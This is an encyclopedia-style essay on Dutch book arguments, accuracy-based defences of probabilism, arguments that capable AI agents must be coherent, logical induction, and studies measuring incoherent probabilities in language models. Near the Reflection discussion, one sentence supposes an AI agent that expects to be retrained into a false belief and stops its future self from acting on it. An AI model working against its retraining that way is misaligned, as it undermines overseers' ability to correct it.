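Pettigrew's 2020 proposal, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that a set of bets counts against someone's rationality only if it loses in every world that is possible from their point of view. The mathematician cannot rule out that Goldbach's conjecture is false, and if it is false, they keep the 95 cents, so the loss is not guaranteed in this sense. Adding the bet on the axioms does not make it guaranteed, because the mathematician cannot rule out that the axioms are true and the conjecture false.

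This view is the most lenient towards the mathematician, but it may excuse too many people. If a world counts as possible whenever a person cannot rule it out, then someone who cannot see that ((P → Q) → P) → P is a tautology may be 0.9 confident of it without fault. The second axiom then applies only to tautologies a person can recognise. This norm is reasonable but weaker than probabilism. How much weaker depends on how well a person must reason before their failure to rule something out excuses them.

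### From calibration to accuracy

Accuracy might be a better substitute for truth than fairness is. Consistent full beliefs can all be accurate, because they can all be true. In 1998, Vineberg used calibration to consider whether something similar holds for degrees of belief. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it snows on 60% of the days for which they gave a 60% chance of snow, and likewise for every other probability they give. Incoherence makes perfect calibration impossible. If a forecaster gives snow a 60% chance and no snow a 60% chance every day, at least one of those figures must be wrong, because the actual proportions of days with and without snow add up to 100%.

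Calibration works well for snow because there are many similar days to count. Vineberg points out that the existence of leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, belongs to no natural group of cases. The same is true of Goldbach's conjecture. One could group it with all unproven conjectures, or only with those that computers have checked up to enormous numbers, and the proportion of true ones would probably differ. She doubts that people should aim for calibration when the choice of group is arbitrary.

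Judging forecasters by calibration can also favor the less accurate one. Suppose it snows every second day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of snow is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 90% on days when it snows and 10% on days when it doesn't. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because it snows on all of their 90% days, but their forecast is closer to the truth every day.

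James Joyce's "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism" (1998) bases an argument for probabilism on closeness of this kind. Joyce uses "gradational accuracy" to mean how close a person's degrees of belief come to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square each gap and add up the results. Suppose someone is 0.6 confident that it will rain and 0.6 confident that it won't. If it rains, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, so the inaccuracy score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the score is the same. Someone who is 0.5 confident of each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The incoherent person is therefore less accurate than the coherent one whether or not it rains.

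The bettor at the racecourse is in the same position. Some coherent figures do slightly better in every outcome:

| Confidence in Alder, Birch, "Alder or Birch" | Alder wins | Birch wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.430 |
| 4/15, 4/15, 8/15 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.427 |

Joyce proved that this happens to every incoherent set of degrees of belief, for any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions. With squared error, it never happens to a coherent set. The argument requires no bookmaker and no assumptions about what the person wants or whether they value a pair of bets at the sum of their separate values.

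Whether incoherence is a mistake about accuracy depends on how one measures inaccuracy. Suppose one adds up the gaps between credences and truth values without squaring them. Then someone with credence 0.6 in each of two contradictory propositions scores 1.0 whichever is true, and so does someone with credence 0.5 in each. Joyce's conditions exclude this measure, but Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce had not justified excluding it. Full beliefs don't raise this difficulty, because no one needs a measure of inaccuracy to show that two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

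It is also unclear what the theorem requires of people. Daoust (2020) distinguishes a weak and a strong interpretation of such arguments. On the strong interpretation, which he finds in Joyce, the arguments show that a person ought to be consistent. But someone may learn that another set of opinions would be more accurate and have no way to find out which one, as Goldbach's conjecture shows.

### Goldbach's conjecture and accuracy

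Suppose again that the conjecture is true. The mathematician, who is 0.95 confident of it and 0.05 confident of its negation, has a squared error of 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005. Someone who is fully confident of the conjecture has an error of 0. Since the conjecture is true in every mathematically possible case, the fully confident person is more accurate in all of them. If the conjecture is false, someone with no confidence in it is more accurate in every case. So the mathematician is sure to be less accurate than they could be, but they do not know in which direction to move, and moving to full confidence would go beyond their evidence.

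One can avoid this result by counting every case that the mathematician cannot rule out, as Pettigrew does with bets. Full confidence then no longer does better in every case. If the conjecture is false, the fully confident person scores 2, while the mathematician scores 0.9025 + 0.9025 = 1.805. The problem of logical ignorance therefore also arises for the accuracy account, as does the choice of how much ignorance to excuse.

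But the appeal to accuracy avoids Vineberg's original objection to fairness. The mathematician knows that 0.95 cannot be the fair quotient, so they cannot sensibly hold that it is. They also know that the perfectly accurate degree of belief is 1 or 0, but 0.95 can still be a sensible estimate. By their own figures, they should expect a squared error on the conjecture of 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. Raising their confidence to 1 would increase the expected error slightly, to 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A person can therefore aim at accuracy with an intermediate degree of belief while knowing that the proposition is necessarily true or necessarily false.

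In her 2001 paper, Vineberg concludes that there is no single concept of partial belief, so there is no reason to expect one answer about whether incoherence is inconsistency. For the concept she regards as central, on which partial beliefs aim at accuracy, she thinks coherence is analogous to the consistency of full beliefs in important respects.

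## The argument that capable AI agents must be probabilistic

Philosophers use Dutch books to argue about what people ought to believe, but some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict how machines will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a well-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins by asking how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason in probabilities. His coherence argument is that an agent whose choices fit no set of probabilities and utilities will sometimes defeat its own aims, and a capable agent will not visibly do that.

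### Yudkowsky's coin

Yudkowsky's simplest example of a self-defeating agent is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to receive a mushroom slice and pay a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and end up with the slice they started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another available strategy does strictly better.

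He applies the same test to an agent that gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. He offers to take one apple from the agent and give back 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. The agent values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses a fifth of an apple. Probabilities that sum to less than 1 lead to the opposite mistake. If they sum to 0.9, the agent values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at only 0.99 and refuses to give up one apple for them.

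Yudkowsky then restates the argument as a Dutch book against a market-maker who buys and sells each bet at the same price. He admits that newcomers will question this assumption, and that offering such prices in real life is a bad idea because the other party may know more. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer story in which the agent only has to prefer more apples to fewer.

But Yudkowsky's story about apples also assumes a proof that agents who avoid dominated strategies multiply utilities by some quantity. The story is only meant to show that these quantities must sum to 1. Without that proof, an agent with figures of 60% and 70% could notice that it will get 0.8 apples either way, and decline. Vineberg's positive view covers only people who follow the expectation rule, but Yudkowsky's argument requires that capable agents do follow it.

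Yudkowsky refers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the missing proof, which he says he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. He instead gives a glimpse of the idea using the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss may first end the game with nothing. Someone with these preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million option and, if the game continues, another penny to switch back. They would have done better not to switch at all. But this example starts from known probabilities, so it concerns how an agent should use probabilities, not whether it must have them. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his demonstrations are not proofs, only intuitive arguments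 that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

Yudkowsky's prediction is also limited to how an agent's behaviour looks from outside. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as a fixed budget allows will act as if each life had a consistent price, even if he never lets himself think of one. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, but adds that a machine will still look coherent to humans if it goes in circles in ways too subtle for them to notice. This makes the prediction harder to refute, but it also means we can infer little from it about what the machine believes.

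### Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that Dutch books constrain an agent's credences and not its preferences. An agent can obey every probability axiom and still have gaps in its preferences. Offered a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album, a person may not prefer either to the other, and may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar. This person can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, because either two utilities are equal or one is larger.

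Such gaps seem to make the person exploitable. They might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley answers that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They will then refuse the second swap, and this policy never forces them to act against a preference.

Vineberg questions whether incoherent credences expose an agent to a Dutch book. Thornley does not dispute that they do, but gaps in preference raise a problem for this claim too. An agent with a gap between a bet and a sum of money may have no single price at which it would both buy and sell the bet, and the bookmaker needs such a price.

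Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that capable systems would avoid all exploitation. Developers' efforts to make AI systems competent will probably make them less exploitable, but complete immunity may bring little benefit. Being exploitable does no harm unless somebody knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and has suitable goods to offer. Bales cites Vineberg's encyclopedia entry for this point. Coherence also does not protect against lies, threats or traders with better information.

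Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could spend on teaching it about financial markets, and exact expected utility maximization is too hard to compute when an agent distinguishes very many possibilities. Company boards survive in a harsh environment even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those in the pizza example.

Bales thinks that even if the argument succeeded, we could predict very little from it alone. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may value different foods at different times, so its preferences need not be circular. With enough freedom in assigning utilities, one can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the pressure to avoid exploitation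 will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in the situations they meet most often.

### Vineberg's objections and a prediction about behaviour

Vineberg does not seem to have written about AI. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists no publications by her on the subject, so applying her objections to Yudkowsky's argument is an inference.

Vineberg's main objection has less force here. She holds that a person can have degrees of belief without using them to value anything, and that incoherence need not be irrational. Yudkowsky can agree with both points, because his argument is about agents that do make choices, and he claims only that their choices will look as if they came from probabilities. Whether an agent has a good excuse for losing part of an apple doesn't affect whether it will keep losing apples.

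Vineberg's objections have more force in another way, because Yudkowsky's argument relies on losses, or at least the agent's efforts to avoid them. These are supposed to make capable agents coherent, so the objections to the literal reading of the Dutch book argument apply again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a small sure loss can be better than the chance of a larger one.

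Vineberg also describes conditions under which incoherent odds do cost money. In forced betting, an agent has to post odds, and an opponent chooses the stakes and decides who buys and who sells. The agent may still avoid a loss, because the opponent may choose bets that favour the agent or fail to find a Dutch book that depends on a very complicated logical truth. In competitive betting, both sides try to gain as much as they can. Vineberg agrees that an agent forced to bet against an opponent who plays optimally for profit should post coherent odds, since the opponent could otherwise bankrupt it.

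An AI system that has to quote prices to professional traders would be close to this situation, and Yudkowsky's prediction is most plausible here. But the prices need not match the system's beliefs. Suppose its internal estimates for heads and tails are 0.6 and 0.7. Before quoting prices, it could divide each estimate by their sum, 1.3, and post about 0.46 and 0.54. Nobody could make a Dutch book against these prices, though its estimates would still be incoherent.

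### Agents that learn

A capable agent also has to update its beliefs as it gets evidence. The standard rule is conditionalization, which says that an agent that learns E should become as confident of A as it previously was of A given E. That conditional confidence is the agent's earlier confidence in "A and E" divided by its earlier confidence in E. Paul Teller first reported David Lewis's Dutch book argument for this rule in 1973. Philosophers call this kind of Dutch book a Dutch strategy because the bookmaker places the bets at different times.

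Suppose a shipping company's AI agent is 0.5 confident that there will be a storm tonight, and 0.8 confident that a ship will be late given a storm. It is therefore 0.4 confident that there will be a storm and the ship will be late. But it plans to be only 0.6 confident that the ship will be late if the storm comes. Today a bookmaker sells it three bets:

- for 40 cents, a bet that pays $1 if there is a storm and the ship is late;
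- for 40 cents, a bet that pays 80 cents if there is no storm;
- for 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if there is a storm.

If the storm comes, the bookmaker returns and pays the agent 60 cents for a bet that pays the bookmaker $1 if the ship is late. Each bet is fair by the agent's figures at the time.

| Result | Cost of today's bets | Received from today's bets | Later bet | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
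| No storm | −90¢ | +80¢ | none | −10¢ |
| Storm, ship late | −90¢ | +120¢ | −40¢ | −10¢ |
| Storm, ship on time | −90¢ | +20¢ | +60¢ | −10¢ |

The loss is the gap between 0.8 and 0.6, multiplied by the agent's 0.5 confidence in a storm. If the agent planned to become too confident instead, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

Vineberg explains in her entry that this strategy works only if the agent has fixed its rule in advance, because the bookmaker used the planned figure of 0.6 to set up the third bet. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bookmaker cannot set up a sure loss for an agent with no such plan, even if the agent later departs from conditionalization. The argument therefore shows at most that agents should not commit to a rule other than conditionalization.

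The agent must also be sure to learn whether there is a storm. More generally, the things it might learn have to form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. J. Dmitri Gallow showed that when they overlap, a Dutch strategy can work even against agents who conditionalize. Suppose an agent knows that at least one of two fair coins landed heads, and so is 1/3 confident that both did. It will learn either that the first coin landed heads or that the second did. Conditionalizing on either fact raises its confidence in two heads to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a bet on two heads from the agent for 33 cents and sell it back for 50.

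Vineberg accepts that a plan to break the rule involves a kind of inconsistency, since the agent's present confidence in A given E conflicts with the confidence it plans to have. But she thinks incoherence at a single time is more like holding contradictory full beliefs than this inconsistency is.

Christensen gives an example that provides a stronger reason to doubt that every sure loss reveals inconsistency. It concerns Reflection, the principle that if you suppose you will later have a certain degree of confidence in something, your confidence in it on that supposition should be the same. Someone has just taken a drug whose only effect is that they will soon believe they can fly. Reflection requires them to be confident that they can fly, given that they will soon think so, and it would be foolish to comply. Yet if they are sure the drug will work, a bookmaker can buy a bet that they can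 fly from them for a cent now and sell it back for 99 cents in an hour. They lose 98 cents whatever happens, although their present opinions take proper account of the drug.

Huttegger replies that violating Reflection departs from an ideal of consistency even when it is the best option available. Vineberg finds this less plausible for Reflection than for the probability axioms. An AI agent that expected someone to retrain it into a false belief would be in a similar position. A capable agent might prevent the loss by stopping its future self from betting, without changing its present beliefs.

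### A weaker standard for limited reasoners

Yudkowsky's caveat about computation raises the question of what standard an agent could meet if it cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that an agent would have to know every logical truth to be safe from all Dutch books.

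The same researchers had proposed a weaker standard a year earlier, in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market with a share for every statement in a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems. A trader is a method for deciding each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. It exploits the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. Roughly, a trader is polynomial-time if its daily calculations do not grow too quickly as the days pass.

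This standard permits a reasoner to lose some money, provided that no such trader can keep increasing its winnings forever with limited risk. It also permits Dutch books that take too much work to find. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet it. Its prices eventually settle down, because if one swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. If there is no efficient way to predict remote digits of π, a logical inductor also learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7, long before it can calculate the digit.

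An agent can therefore be incoherent on any particular day and still meet a demanding standard of reasoning. It can have intermediate confidence in an unproven theorem, as Vineberg thinks a sensible mathematician should. The standard fits Yudkowsky's prediction once he allows for limited computation, but it requires coherence only in the long run, which may be very long. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical" because the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. They also treat probabilities as prices from the start, so their results give no independent reason to think that beliefs must be tied to bets.

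### Incoherence in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how incoherent AI systems' reported probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave fifteen models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked how likely it was that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. They asked about fourteen events, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They then treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked.

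In one case a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. This is the reverse of the racecourse bettor's error, and it guarantees the bookmaker about 1.1 cents per dollar. The racecourse bettor's probabilities would guarantee 3.3 cents. The bookmaker's average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

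The results are mixed evidence for the prediction. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate (the rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings). But GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general capability did not guarantee coherence on this task. Its coherence also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar put the questions, which resembles the dependence on form that Ramsey called absurd. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its answers less coherent, while asking all fourteen questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence.

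In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast when they tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about future political, economic and social events. When they asked the questions in separate chats, most sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4.

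They also tested how models learn. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from the results of experiments, given all the probabilities it needed for an exact calculation. Models that answered without first reasoning step by step departed widely from Bayes' rule, the formula for conditionalizing, and ended up giving the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact answer, though Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code to do so in a harder version of the task. Poor updating made the models worse at their task even though no bookmaker was involved. This supports the prediction better than a hypothetical Dutch book does, at least for tasks where the correct probabilities are known.

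It is less clear what the incoherent answers reveal about belief. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), either the model's underlying beliefs violate the axioms or its reports don't convey them faithfully. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the model can apply elementary rules of probability but lacks a lasting representation shared across separate chats. If each chat counts as a separate agent, there may be no single agent whose beliefs conflict, although a company that let the model quote prices in all of those chats could still lose money.

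Models might also become coherent without anyone exploiting them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposed using the size of the best Dutch book against a model's answers as a penalty, which developers could apply in training. A model trained this way might report coherent probabilities whenever asked, but, as with posted odds, its other choices could still depend on incoherent estimates.
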